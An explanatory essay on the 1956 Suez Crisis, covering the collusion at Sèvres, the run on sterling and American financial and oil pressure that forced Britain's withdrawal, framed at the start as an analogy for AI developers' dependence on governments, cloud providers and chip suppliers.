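# The 1956 Suez Crisis and the Dependence of AI Developers on Governments, Cloud Providers and Chip Suppliers

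## What happened at Suez in 1956, and why compare it with AI companies?

The Suez Crisis was an international conflict over control of the Suez Canal, which runs through Egypt and joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. In July 1956, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the canal. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt at the end of October, against the wishes of the United States. They were winning on the ground when Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, and four weeks later Britain promised to withdraw all its troops. Meanwhile, the United States, Britain's most important ally, was holding back dollars and oil that Britain needed.

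Suez is compared with AI companies because a party that relies on others for something vital may be unable to act against their wishes. An AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It needs compute, the specialised chips and data centre capacity used to train and run those models. A cloud provider, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, is a company that rents out compute. A backer is any government, investor or supplier whose money, contracts or compute a developer relies on. The question is whether backers could stop a developer from releasing a model they thought too dangerous, or from holding back one they wanted released, as the United States, on the usual account, stopped Britain at Suez.

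### From the dam to the withdrawal

The canal opened in 1869. The company that operated it had an Egyptian charter, but the British government had owned 44 per cent of the shares since 1875. By the 1950s the canal mattered most for oil. Western Europe imported about two million barrels a day from the Middle East, and 1.2 million of them came through the canal. British troops guarded it from a huge base in Egypt until June 1956.

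The quarrel began over a dam that Nasser wanted to build at Aswan, on the Nile. He was negotiating a World Bank loan that depended on American and British support. On 19 July 1956 the United States withdrew its offer of support. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Waldorf Astoria, New York, October 9, 1956* (1956), an American official later explained that it did so because Egypt's economic position had changed since the offer and its government had been acutely unfriendly, including by recognising Communist China. Britain pulled out too. Selwyn Lloyd, the Foreign Secretary, told the Commons on 25 July that the government did not think it "feasible in present circumstances" to take part, according to Hansard (1956), the record of parliamentary debates.

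Nasser answered the next day, 26 July, in a speech in Alexandria. He announced that Egypt was taking over the canal company and would use the canal's income to pay for the dam. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, already regarded Nasser as the chief enemy of British interests in the region and began planning an invasion that month.

The American government wanted a negotiated settlement. President Dwight Eisenhower suggested a conference of the countries that used the canal, and 22 of them met in London in August. A majority backed international operation of the canal, and Robert Menzies, the Australian prime minister, took the proposal to Cairo, where Nasser rejected it. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, then proposed an association of canal users. Eisenhower warned Eden that using force before every peaceful route had failed would outrage the American public. Britain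 and France went along with the diplomacy but kept preparing for war.

By early October Britain and France had the troops but no respectable excuse to use them. Shlaim (1997), in *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956*, reconstructs how they got one. On 14 October a French general, Maurice Challe, visited Eden at his country house and proposed that Israel attack Egypt, so that Britain and France could step in as if to separate the two sides and protect the canal. Eden liked the plan but did not want to ask the Israelis himself. From 22 to 24 October French and Israeli leaders met in a private villa at Sèvres, outside Paris, and British representatives joined them on the first and last days. All three governments wanted Nasser gone. The French blamed him for the rebellion in Algeria, and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, also wanted the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea.

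Under their agreement, Israel would launch a large attack on the evening of 29 October. Britain and France would then call on both sides to stop fighting and pull back ten miles from the canal, and would ask Egypt alone to accept a temporary occupation of key points along it. Shlaim argues that this last demand was included so that Egypt could not agree. When Egypt refused, British and French forces would attack early on 31 October. A British official signed for his government, subject to its approval.

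Lloyd later denied that any of this was collusion. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting records his claim that the British had "merely stated what would be our reactions if certain things happened". That defence is hard to accept, because the signed document gives dates and hours. Eden denied knowing in advance that Israel would attack, and ordered Britain's copy of the document destroyed. The Israeli copy survived and became public in 1996. The secrecy also meant that Britain went to war without telling the United States, whose support it would need.

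Israel invaded the Sinai peninsula on 29 October, as planned. The ultimatum followed the next day, Egypt rejected it, and on 31 October British and French aircraft began bombing Egyptian airfields. Paratroopers did not land near Port Said, at the canal's northern end, until 5 November, and the seaborne landings came the day after. Opposition had almost a week to build while Britain had achieved little beyond the bombing, and the fighting had closed the canal that Britain said it was protecting.

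Much of the opposition came through the United Nations. Dulles introduced a resolution in the General Assembly, which adopted it in the early hours of 2 November by 64 votes to 5, with 6 abstentions, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 997 (ES-I)* (1956) asked everyone in the fighting to cease fire immediately and halt troop movements, but it addressed its call for withdrawal only to "the parties to the armistice agreements", meaning Israel and its Arab neighbours, not Britain and France. Washington nonetheless took compliance to mean that all foreign troops must leave Egypt.

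The British cabinet agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November, the day of the American presidential election, when British troops were in Port Said and Egypt still held most of the canal. Historians dispute how far the drain on Britain's reserves, rather than diplomacy or events on the battlefield, led to that decision. Harold Macmillan, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, thought a ceasefire would be enough to satisfy the Americans. He was wrong, according to *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* by Boughton (2001), a former official historian of the International Monetary Fund. On 3 December Britain announced that it would withdraw by 22 December, and financial rescue followed within days. Israeli troops stayed in Gaza and Sinai until March 1957. The canal reopened in April under Egyptian control.

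Eden resigned in January 1957. His successor, Macmillan, had been one of the strongest supporters of the operation before becoming one of the strongest advocates of ending it. Jewish Virtual Library's *America And The Suez Crisis*, which reproduces a State Department history, says that Washington's public censure contributed to Eden's fall and that relations between Britain and the United States had recovered by March.

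### The ally and the rival

Britain faced a hostile power during the Suez crisis, the Soviet Union, but the crisis was more than a contest between the two. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eden asking what position Britain would be in if stronger states attacked it with "rocket techniques", and declared that his government was determined to crush the aggressors by force. In another letter, he proposed to Eisenhower that American and Soviet forces act together to stop the fighting. *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower, Sir Anthony Eden, M. Mollet* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1956) prints the letters.

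The White House called this "unthinkable". In its statement, it discussed at length the revolt in Hungary, which Soviet troops were then crushing. It also warned that if new forces entered the Middle East without a UN mandate, every UN member, including the United States, would have a duty to oppose them. So in the same week, the American government was leading the diplomatic campaign against its allies' invasion and warning the Soviet Union not to attack those allies.

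The United States shared Britain's aim of keeping Soviet influence out of the Middle East, but it objected to the invasion because it thought an attack by two old colonial powers would have the opposite effect. Engelsberg Ideas' *Britain's Suez catastrophe* argues that Eden had accepted the role of junior partner but believed that a junior partner could still act freely in matters it considered vital. The plan assumed that Washington would complain and then acquiesce, and Britain had not prepared for its ally to refuse help.

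### Why the pound was exposed

Britain needed dollars more than any other kind of help. In the 1950s governments generally fixed the value of their currencies against the dollar and promised to defend that rate, called the parity. The pound's parity was $2.80. When more people wanted to sell pounds than to buy them, the Bank of England had to buy the surplus to stop the price from falling below the parity. It paid with its reserves of gold and dollars. Britain could not print dollars, so it could keep its promise only while the reserves lasted.

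A speculative attack occurs when many holders of a currency expect a government to abandon its fixed exchange rate and sell heavily to get out first. Sellers stand to gain much more than they risk losing. Britain had last devalued on 18 September 1949, when it cut the pound from $4.03 to $2.80. Anyone who had changed £100 into $403 just beforehand could change it back into nearly £144 just afterwards. Without a devaluation, they would have lost little more than the cost of the two transactions.

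The 1949 devaluation had given British exporters a cheaper pound, but it had also shown that a British government would abandon its promised exchange rate under enough pressure. After a second devaluation within ten years, foreign holders would have concluded that pounds were not safe to keep. The Bank of England therefore tried to hold at least $2 billion in reserve. Boughton writes that it assumed markets would take anything lower as a sign that the parity was in doubt. But with such a floor, each loss that brings the reserves closer to it gives holders another reason to sell.

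Many of those holders were governments. The sterling area was a group of countries, mostly in the Commonwealth and the colonies, that banked in London. *British Management of the Sterling Area 1950-1958* (Schenk, 1991) identifies its defining features: members tied their currencies to the pound, kept their national reserves in pounds, and applied common controls on exchange with the outside world while money moved fairly freely between them and Britain. When a rubber exporter in Malaya earned dollars, for example, those dollars ended up in a common pool in London and Malaya received a claim in sterling. Britain had also run up large sterling debts during the war. India alone held £1,321 million in 1945, up from £40 million before the war, largely because Britain had paid for troops and supplies there on credit. By early 1950 Britain owed the area's members £2,541 million and had central reserves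 of about £900 million.

Many economists at the time, and many historians since, took those two figures as proof that the system constantly endangered Britain. Schenk disagrees. The common pool relied on members not all needing dollars at once, and her evidence suggests that for most of the decade the balances did the reserves no harm or even helped them. That is a good answer to the charge that the sterling area was ruining Britain, but it is less reassuring about a bad month. Britain had to meet any selling of sterling with the dollars it had on hand, and those could run out in a few weeks even if the system was sound over ten years.

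Exchange controls still limited how freely holders of pounds could sell them for dollars, but there were legal ways around the controls that could reduce Britain's reserves. British residents could buy dollar securities with pounds from dealers in Hong Kong or Kuwait, who then sold the pounds for dollars on a free market. The authorities closed that route only in 1957. Traders could also change the timing of their payments. A British importer who feared a devaluation could pay a dollar bill early, and a foreign customer who owed pounds could pay late.

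Britain had a surplus on its current account, roughly its trade and income from abroad, throughout 1956 and 1957, but it was still vulnerable to a loss of confidence in sterling and a loss of oil. Ivone Kirkpatrick, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had described the danger in a letter on 10 September 1956. If Nasser gained control of Middle Eastern oil and cut it off for a year or two, he wrote, Britain would lose its gold reserves, then the sterling area, and then the ability to pay for its defence. Kirkpatrick was explaining why Britain could not let Nasser win, but the invasion put the same reserves at risk much sooner.

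The one public institution Britain could turn to was the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which governments had founded in 1944, in part to "give confidence" to its members through short-term credits (Boughton, 1997, *From Suez to Tequila*). Each member has a quota, which limits how much foreign currency it can take out, or draw. A stand-by arrangement is a promise of more currency that the member can draw if needed, and in 1956 the IMF was still working out what policy conditions to attach to one. Britain was the second-largest member, with a quota of $1.3 billion, and could expect a modest drawing almost as of right.

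A large IMF loan was harder to get, because the IMF's rules forbade it to lend against a "large and sustained" outflow of capital, which is essentially what a run on the pound would be. If the outflow was smaller or briefer, Boughton points out, Britain had enough money and credit of its own to cope without the IMF. Macmillan was counting on Britain's special standing as a founder of the IMF to get around the rule, and he needed American support to do so.

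## How did the United States use money and oil to make Britain withdraw?

American officials put pressure on Britain mostly by waiting. Others were already selling pounds, so the American government did not have to attack the currency. Britain could not support the pound for long without help that depended on the American government. After the fighting closed the canal, Britain also needed American cooperation to replace the oil supplies it had lost.

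### The drain on the reserves

Suppose a trader in New York holds £1 million in November 1956 and fears a devaluation, so he sells his pounds for dollars. If no private buyer wants them at close to $2.80, the Bank of England has to buy them, and its reserves fall by about $2.8 million toward the $2 billion floor.

Most holders of pounds could not follow this from day to day, because the government announced the level of the reserves only once a month. November's losses would become public on 4 December. If they had taken the reserves below $2 billion, people who had kept their pounds until then would have a new reason to sell, and the Bank would have fewer dollars left to pay them. Washington did not have to wait for the announcement. In *Suez and the United States*, a telegram to US Treasury Secretary George Humphrey on 22 November, Macmillan (1956) mentioned that Humphrey's officials received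 the British figures every week.

The reserves stood at $2,385 million on 30 June, according to Hansard (1956). On 4 December Macmillan told the Commons, in a statement that Hansard (1956) also prints, that they had fallen by $57 million from July to September, $84 million in October and $279 million in November. The official announcement that day, Hansard's *Gold and Dollar Position* (1956), put them at $1,965 million on 30 November. Taking away each loss in turn gives the levels in between:

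| Date in 1956 | Fall since previous date | Reserves | Compared with the $2 billion floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | – | $2,385 million | $385 million above |
| 30 September | $57 million | $2,328 million | $328 million above |
| 31 October | $84 million | $2,244 million | $244 million above |
| 30 November | $279 million | $1,965 million | $35 million below |

Britain had $244 million to spare when it began bombing Egypt. It lost $279 million in November, $35 million more than it could spare. Some later accounts say it lost the whole $279 million in the first days of the month, before the ceasefire, but that figure covers the whole month. The mistake may come from Macmillan's disputed claim to the cabinet that Britain had lost £100 million in the first week, since £100 million was worth $280 million.

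Britain's position was even weaker than these figures suggest. Macmillan said that the reserves would have fallen by about $230 million from July to September without the windfall from the sale of the Trinidad Oil Company. Without that sale, they would have been only about $70 million above the floor at the end of October. Even if no one sold another pound, two payments due in December would have taken the reserves down to about $1.73 billion. Britain had to pay about $180 million on the last day of the month on its postwar loans from the United States and Canada. It also owed about $50 million in gold or dollars to the European Payments Union, through which western European countries settled their debts with one another.

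Trade did not cause the losses. Macmillan blamed them almost entirely on international tension, and Boughton treats them as a speculative attack on a country with reasonably sound policies and a current account surplus. The Spectator (1956) said that Britain was not in an economic crisis, though it admitted that this seemed paradoxical after such a month.

Panic explains most of the dollars lost in November, but not all of them. When Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the opposition, asked what explained the November figure, Macmillan could not yet separate the effects of traders changing the timing of their payments, holders of sterling switching into other currencies, and oil purchases he had authorised himself. On the most pessimistic view of what the oil would cost, he also expected the current account only to balance over the year to June 1957.

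Britain's problem was that people expected it to run out of dollars. A large enough loan could change their minds in a day, whereas a country that buys more abroad than it can pay for has to export more or spend less, which takes months or years. But Britain could get such a loan only from the United States or with its agreement.

### What Macmillan expected from Washington

The British government also owned American securities worth between $750 million and $1 billion, which did not count towards its reserves. Nearly all of them were industrial and commercial holdings that it did not want to sell. It could borrow against them instead, but the obvious lenders were American.

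Britain's other possible lender was the IMF. Drawing more than a modest part of its quota required the approval of the IMF's board, where the United States, as the largest member, had the most votes. The board could also cite the rule against financing a large outflow of capital as a reason to refuse.

Direct aid from Washington would have been slower. On 10 September the French ambassador asked Dulles whether the United States would help France find dollars if it had to reroute its ships and buy American oil. Dulles telephoned Eisenhower, who said Congress would have to act. Dulles thought the government could at least waive the interest on Britain's loan. According to the U.S. State Department's published record of the call, he also said the British were in a worse position than the French but were "not holding out their hands".

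Macmillan went to Washington later that month for the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. According to Boughton, he sounded out Humphrey about help for the pound, and Humphrey promised nothing. Macmillan, who had also had a pleasant talk with Eisenhower, still went home confident that he could count on his American friends.

Dulles had given Macmillan a reason to be less confident. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1956) records that on 25 September Dulles told him privately that he hoped Britain would do nothing drastic that might harm Eisenhower's chances of re-election. Macmillan recalled that the Americans had been helpful over a British election and said he would bear it in mind. Five weeks later, and six days before Americans voted, Britain began bombing Egypt. Macmillan seems to have mistaken American goodwill for a promise, even as his government prepared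 to ignore Dulles's request.

Macmillan then did nothing more about money during October. Boughton reports this without giving a reason, but there are several possible ones. The losses did not yet look dangerous, and Boughton describes the reserves as dripping away rather than under attack. Asking for help might also have frightened the markets that the help was meant to calm. In mid-November Macmillan told the American ambassador that he could not go to Washington on his own because the trip would weaken confidence in sterling, and he may have had the same worry about a large request to the IMF a month earlier. American officials would surely also have asked why Britain suddenly needed so much money, and Britain was keeping the real reason, its war plan, secret.

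Macmillan still made a mistake by waiting to ask for the money. In October, the United States did not yet have a British invasion to object to. By the time he asked, Humphrey could demand something in return.

### The oil

Middle Eastern oil reached Europe both through the canal and through pipelines that ran overland to the Mediterranean. On 3 November, saboteurs struck three pumping stations in Syria on the Iraq Petroleum Company's pipeline. Four days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1956), Eisenhower told Dulles that only one pipeline was still operating. He had intelligence that someone had recommended destroying that one too. If it were destroyed, all the oil would have to travel around the Cape of Good Hope, at the southern end of Africa.

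Europe could buy oil from Venezuela and the United States instead, but it would need tankers to carry the oil and often dollars to pay for it. The oil shortage therefore made the dollar shortage worse. Macmillan told the Commons that his first interest was to get the oil, and that he would decide afterwards how to pay for it.

The Middle East Emergency Committee, a group of American oil companies, had drawn up a plan for supplying Europe if oil shipments were interrupted. Officials wanted the companies to share their tankers because they could move more oil together than separately. But sharing tankers without government clearance would have broken American antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

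Senior officials met on 4 November, the day before British paratroopers landed, to discuss whether to put the plan into effect, and agreed to do nothing. According to *Memorandum of a Conversation* (MacArthur, 1956), their main objection was that working closely with Britain and France would damage America's moral position, especially in Asia and Africa. They also saw oil as "one of the best cards we had" for changing British and French policy. Arthur Flemming, who chaired the meeting, summed up the general view, which was that the United States should "play hard-to-get" and let the Europeans make the first move.

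The plan was still on hold when the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy, discussed it on 15 November. Herbert Hoover Jr., who was running the State Department while Dulles recovered from surgery, complained about a newspaper report that Washington was withholding oil to make Britain and France obey the United Nations. He called the report erroneous, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 304th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). Hoover had been at the meeting on 4 November, so there is reason to doubt his denial.

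The newspaper had exaggerated. The United States held back the arrangement that would have let the companies ship oil efficiently, but it did not place an embargo on Britain. Eisenhower believed he had already agreed to let Venezuelan oil go to Europe, and Flemming said more oil was moving from the Gulf Coast to the American east coast to free Venezuelan supplies.

Officials had reasons for caution besides putting pressure on Britain. Humphrey feared that Arab producers would cut off more oil if they learned that American companies were sharing tankers to help Europe. This was a serious objection, because Europe could have ended up with less oil than before. The antitrust problem was a weaker reason for delay, because the Justice Department had a solution ready and was waiting for word from the State Department.

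Holding back was also risky for the United States, because a shortage would hurt European countries that had not invaded Egypt, and Hoover expected them to blame Washington. He wanted the government to act within a day or two. It eventually put the plan into effect around the time Britain and France decided to leave. The State Department's *Referral of the Middle East Item to the U.N. General Assembly* groups both decisions under a single heading that covers 7 November to 4 December.

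### From ceasefire to withdrawal

On 7 November, the day after the ceasefire decision, Eden was pressing to visit Washington the following week with Guy Mollet, the French prime minister. Eisenhower telephoned Eden to suggest postponing the visit. Later that morning Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that British and French troops should leave Egypt before any meeting. Dulles wanted them out within about a week because he feared the situation might otherwise be beyond repair.

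Humphrey made financial help depend on the same thing. He replied to Macmillan's appeals that the United States would support Britain when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". He added that even a cooperative Britain would have trouble getting more than $561 million from the IMF, the most it could draw without applying for a stand-by arrangement. A larger amount, he argued, might cause a run on the IMF.

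Macmillan was hoping for about twice as much. On 16 November he gave his figures to Winthrop Aldrich, the American ambassador. The government's American securities were worth about $900 million, and he assumed that he could borrow two-thirds of that, or $600 million, from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. He thought another $400 million or $500 million from the IMF would then be enough. Aldrich (1956) also reported, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, that Macmillan hoped British troops might start leaving as UN troops arrived, provided that the UN force protected the canal and secured a satisfactory arrangement for running it. Ten days after the ceasefire, Macmillan was asking for American money while still attaching conditions to the withdrawal. The State Department told Aldrich to say nothing beyond what it had already sent to its embassies.

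The Americans who could help were also hard to reach. Macmillan tried and failed to arrange a meeting with Humphrey in late November. Dulles was convalescing in Florida from 18 November. Eisenhower held a White House conference on 20 November and spoke to Humphrey by telephone the next day, while the American embassy in London was sending telegrams marked for presidential handling. But on 26 November Eisenhower left for a working holiday in Georgia.

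In his telegram to Humphrey on 22 November, Macmillan conceded that the losses had become "much worse since our interventions", but insisted that Britain's basic position was sound if it could hold on until confidence returned. He appealed to the two countries' shared interest, writing that an economic disaster for the free world would be a major victory for the communists, and that Britain and the United States could prevent it only by acting quickly. He did not name a sum or offer a date for leaving Egypt. He asked Lord Harcourt, who represented Britain at the IMF, to discuss the details.

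Boughton suspects that Humphrey found such warnings fanciful. But Humphrey did not think the pound was safe. A week earlier he had told the National Security Council that he was very anxious about Britain's finances. Withholding help from an ally whose collapse he feared was a risk for the United States too, and it made sense only if he expected Britain to give in before the pound collapsed.

Britain was already moving towards withdrawal by late November. Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, noted in an *Aide Memoire* that Selwyn Lloyd brought him definite proposals before leaving New York on 27 November. Lloyd had promised a public statement for the 29th. On the 28th Hammarskjöld heard that the statement would be late because the British needed to consult the French and hold more discussions in London. He replied that a late withdrawal worried him more than a late announcement. The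 British could perhaps have kept consulting for some time if the reserve figures had not been due on 4 December.

### The agreement of 3 December

Macmillan needed to announce a rescue alongside the losses. Humphrey was away until Monday 3 December, also the first day at work for Per Jacobsson, the new head of the IMF, which left one day to settle everything. The British cabinet accepted the UN's demand for withdrawal and set a deadline of 22 December. Macmillan's representatives then called on Humphrey to find out what Britain would get in return.

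Humphrey began by repeating that his government could not support a large IMF operation. Then, to his visitors' astonishment, he dropped the objection and proposed that Britain draw $561 million immediately and arrange a stand-by for another $739 million. The total of $1.3 billion was Britain's entire quota. Boughton quotes one of the British participants as saying that Humphrey wanted to show the world that sterling could withstand any attack. Humphrey may have been sincerely worried about a run on the IMF, but his worry disappeared very quickly once the troops were leaving.

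The terms were better than Macmillan had hoped for in November. He had wanted $1 billion or slightly more from the IMF and an American loan combined, and now he could expect $1.3 billion from the IMF alone. The United States also promised a loan against Britain's American securities if he asked for one. The US Treasury agreed to recommend that Congress change the terms of the postwar loan, which would spare Britain about $82 million in interest that year. The first IMF drawing alone would lift the reserves from $1,965 million to about $2,526 million, more than Britain had held before Nasser took the canal.

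The stand-by could help even if Britain never used it, because the more dollars the Bank of England had behind it, the worse a bet against the pound became. Humphrey and Jacobsson both thought the package had to be big enough to impress the market.

When Macmillan announced the November loss of reserves the next day, members of parliament whistled in dismay, Time reported. In the same speech, he said that Britain was going to the IMF and could borrow from the United States. Boughton believes that without this support Britain would have had to abandon the pound's fixed exchange rate. The payments due in December make that plausible, but nobody can be sure, because traders learned of the rescue at the same time as they learned that reserves had fallen below the floor.

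Harold Wilson, speaking for the Labour opposition, complained that Macmillan should have gone to the IMF three weeks earlier, which might have stopped some of the speculation. An earlier loan might well have done so, but Humphrey would have had the same reason to refuse it in mid-November, when Britain still had an army at Port Said and no date for removing it.

The IMF's rule on capital outflows was still an obstacle to the loan, and Jacobsson and Harcourt met on 5 December to find a way around it. Harcourt admitted that the money would pay for a capital outflow. Jacobsson suggested that much of the outflow was really connected with trade, because importers and exporters were changing the timing of their payments. Boughton considers this argument a stretch. Harcourt made the better argument that, without the loan, Britain would struggle to keep moving towards letting foreigners freely exchange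 the pounds they earned through trade.

The IMF's staff then told the board openly that Britain needed the money for its capital account, and warned that refusing might harm the international financial system. Both points had also been true in November. The difference was that the United States now supported the loan. The board approved it on 10 December, on the understanding that Britain would repay it within three years (Hansard, 1956). Egypt, which also borrowed from the IMF during the crisis, abstained.

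## Was it really money that stopped the British?

On 6 November the British Cabinet halted its troops' advance in Egypt, although they were winning, and at the end of the month it agreed to withdraw them. There is good evidence that a shortage of dollars forced the withdrawal. The evidence that it forced the ceasefire is weaker, and some of it rests on a figure that Macmillan may have invented, or may never have given.

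### What Macmillan told the Cabinet

Several accounts by or about the leading ministers credit Macmillan with the ceasefire. Eden wrote in his memoirs that a run on the pound had threatened disaster for the whole economy. Macmillan's authorised biographer, Alistair Horne, wrote that Macmillan decided the issue by telling his colleagues that the reserves had fallen by £100 million, or $280 million, in a week. In these accounts Macmillan also told them that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was among those selling pounds, and that Washington would block an IMF loan until Britain ceased fire.

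Most of this was untrue, according to the historian Kunz (1990), who compared it with British and American financial records. Only the claim about the IMF was accurate. On 7 November, the day after the Cabinet met, Macmillan learned that the loss for the first week of the month was $85 million, less than a third of the figure in Horne's biography. The month's losses did not reach $200 million until 16 November. The American government's holdings of sterling fell by only £4 million between the end of September and the end of December, and the first records of heavy selling in New York date from 20 and 21 November.

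Kunz concludes that Macmillan knew he was misleading the Cabinet. She argues that he was too shrewd to confuse pounds with dollars on such an occasion and could expect nobody to contradict him. R. A. Butler, a former Chancellor, knew enough to question the figures but had long disliked the military plan. Eden was too ill to fight his most capable colleague.

That explains why Macmillan might have lied, but it doesn't show that he did. On Kunz's evidence, he received the correct figure the day after the meeting. He could have asked for a running total beforehand, but she doesn't show that he had one. Confusing dollars with pounds is also more plausible than she allows, because $85 million misread as £85 million is close to £100 million.

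Or Macmillan may never have given the £100 million figure that morning. It almost exactly matches the loss for the whole of November. Lucas's *Divided We Stand* describes the Cabinet's discussion on 6 November from the minutes and reports no figure for the reserves. It does report that on 29 November Macmillan told the Cabinet of a $270 million loss for the month. Kunz cites a biography of Butler in which Macmillan announces a loss of $270 million on 6 November. Somebody seems to have moved the number from the later meeting to the earlier one.

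Ministers looking back years later could have done the same with the £100 million, since they heard about the run and the monthly total within a few weeks of each other. This is a guess, but at least one later account, eoinaldo's *A War on Two Fronts*, mixes up the early and monthly losses.

A rival reading of the Treasury's papers clears Macmillan of lying about the reserves but makes an arguably worse charge, that he rejected his officials' consistent warnings about the dangers of using force and did not adequately pass them on to the Cabinet or the Egypt Committee, the smaller group of ministers managing the crisis. On this reading, the reasons he gave on 6 November for his abrupt change of mind were also specious.

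Horne (1996), in *But he didn't plan it so as to replace Eden*, is kinder to Macmillan and harder on the officials, blaming poor Treasury advice, especially over the delay in going to the IMF. He puts the weekly loss at $85 million, not the £100 million he gave in his biography, and finds no official warning stark enough to explain Macmillan's sudden switch. But he also describes Sir Edward Bridges, the Treasury's most senior official, warning that "maximum US support" was essential. Macmillan replied that this was just the trouble. In early September Macmillan was telling the Cabinet that a run on the pound would be better than slow strangulation by Egypt.

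Macmillan, the Chancellor, did warn his colleagues on 30 October that the reserves were falling dangerously fast and that Britain should not alienate Washington more than necessary. By then Israel had attacked and the British and French forces were ready to move. If he took the danger seriously, he needed to say so earlier, while ministers were still choosing a plan.

The minutes of 6 November contain little evidence that ministers based their decision on the reserves. In Lucas's account, Lloyd opened by saying that Britain needed to regain the initiative at the United Nations, win as much American sympathy as possible, and hold its position against the Soviet Union without seeming to give in to threats. Ministers who wanted a ceasefire also cited the danger of Soviet intervention, other Arab states joining Egypt, and UN sanctions on oil. Antony Head, the Minister of Defence, was the most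 prominent opponent of a ceasefire. Britain had publicly promised to occupy the canal area effectively and had not yet done so.

Ministers may have discussed the pound even where the minutes don't mention it, because the Cabinet sometimes kept sensitive economic discussions out of its ordinary minutes. According to notes in the record of 1 December, published in CVCE's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet at 10 Downing Street* (2014), officials first recorded the items on the economy and oil prices in a confidential annex. Lloyd also remembered Macmillan telling him before the meeting on 6 November that financial and economic pressures meant they must stop. According to Lucas, Macmillan then told the Cabinet that if the UN imposed sanctions, "the country was finished". His fear was about the weeks ahead and didn't depend on how much Britain had lost the week before.

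A loss of $85 million, the correct figure, would have left about $2,160 million in the reserves, some $160 million above the floor. At that rate Britain could have gone on for nearly two more weeks before reserves hit the floor. The French were begging for two more days to take the rest of the canal, and the British land commander, General Hugh Stockwell, told reporters that his troops could have reached its southern end in 48 hours.

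So Britain could have afforded two more days of fighting, though it would have struggled to pay for what came afterwards. Lucas gives an estimate of more than $800 million a year for oil from the Western Hemisphere to replace lost Middle Eastern supplies. The Cabinet had a strong financial reason to make peace with Washington soon, but the state of the reserves did not force it to stop fighting that evening.

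### What the currency markets already believed

Even the $85 million loss cannot all have come from American pressure, because traders doubted the pound before Britain invaded. *Suez and Sterling, 1956* (Klug and Smith, 1999) used daily figures for Britain's reserves and for the pound's spot and forward rates. The spot rate is the price for immediate exchange. The forward rate is a price agreed today for exchange on a later date, so it contains information about what traders expect.

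Klug and Smith cite a test by the economist Lars Svensson that uses these prices. The Bank of England had promised to keep the pound from falling below about $2.78, slightly under the parity. Suppose that in August a trader could agree to buy pounds at $2.76 in three months' time. If he were certain that the Bank would still be paying $2.78 in November, he could make two cents on every pound, or $20,000 on £1 million, without risk. Other traders would make the same deal, and their demand would push the forward price up. If the forward price stays below the limit, traders must think there is a real chance the limit will not last.

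Klug and Smith found that the pound's lower limit had lost credibility as early as July, the month Nasser took over the canal company, and that the later losses of reserves were consistent with an exchange rate crisis. Traders therefore already doubted the pound about three months before the invasion gave the United States a reason to punish Britain.

They may have doubted it for longer than that. Naef collected more than 40,000 observations on exchange rates and the Bank of England's interventions from 1952 to 1972, and found that the Bank failed to keep the pound credible in offshore markets, which British controls did not reach. If doubt was common throughout the period, the July result is less surprising and harder to blame on Nasser.

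The American refusal did not create the doubt about sterling, and nobody has found evidence that Washington organised the selling. Eden believed that Washington had encouraged sales in New York, and said that Macmillan was sure of it, but Kunz's figures for American holdings count against them. The refusal may still have made the selling worse, because Britain had lived with the doubt for months without exhausting its reserves, and then lost more than three times as much in November as in October. But the invasion, the closing of the canal and the open quarrel with Washington all came within a few days of one another, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed to the increase.

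In *Sterling in crisis*, Bordo, MacDonald and Oliver (2009) studied the same kinds of daily data for 1964 to 1967 and found four crises in which the pound lost credibility. Foreign help topped up the reserves, and Britain kept its exchange rate until it devalued in November 1967. A government can therefore spend quite a long time defending a rate that traders distrust, provided that somebody lends to it. Britain had no such lender in November 1956. This lack mattered more with each week, so it explains a decision at the end of November better than one on 6 November.

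### The other reasons for a ceasefire

The government had said it was going into Egypt to separate the Israeli and Egyptian armies. In a statement of 3 November, it called the operation "police action" to stop the fighting (Hansard, 1956). Eden had also told the Commons he would be delighted if the UN took over the job. Both statements became awkward once Israel had what it wanted and the UN began to organise a force.

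The trouble started early on 4 November, before any British soldier had landed. Israel's representative at the UN said his country would accept a ceasefire if Egypt did. The Cabinet met that evening to decide whether to go ahead with the parachute landings. According to Lucas, twelve ministers wanted to proceed, four wanted to wait a day, and three wanted to postpone indefinitely. Eden took Butler, Macmillan and Lord Salisbury aside and apparently told them he would have to resign if they did not go ahead. Then news arrived that Israel, after pressure from London and Paris, had added conditions that Egypt would never accept. Most of the ministers laughed and banged the table with relief.

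The relief ended on 5 November, when Israel took its last objective, Sharm el-Sheikh, and told the UN that it would stop fighting. When the Cabinet met the next morning, it again faced the problem that had badly divided it two days earlier. It did not need a false figure from Macmillan to make it waver. The end of the Israeli campaign also let ministers stop without admitting failure, because they could say that the police action had worked.

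Just after midnight in New York on 5 November, the General Assembly voted 57 to 0 to repeat its demand for a ceasefire and to set up the UN force. Britain and France were among the 19 countries that abstained. Sir Pierson Dixon, Britain's ambassador to the UN, complained that the British were being placed in the same low category as the Russians who were bombing Budapest. But when Eden telephoned him on the morning of 6 November, Dixon thought he could hold on until the end of the week, so condemnation alone did not require a ceasefire that day.

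Sanctions, however, would have threatened Britain's oil supply. On 2 November, Lloyd had warned that a cut in American oil might force Britain to occupy Kuwait and Qatar. Two days later, when Lloyd reported that delegates in New York were discussing oil sanctions, Macmillan is supposed to have exclaimed, "Oil sanctions! That finishes it." The diplomatic and economic explanations overlap because Macmillan feared the UN most when it might interfere with Britain's oil.

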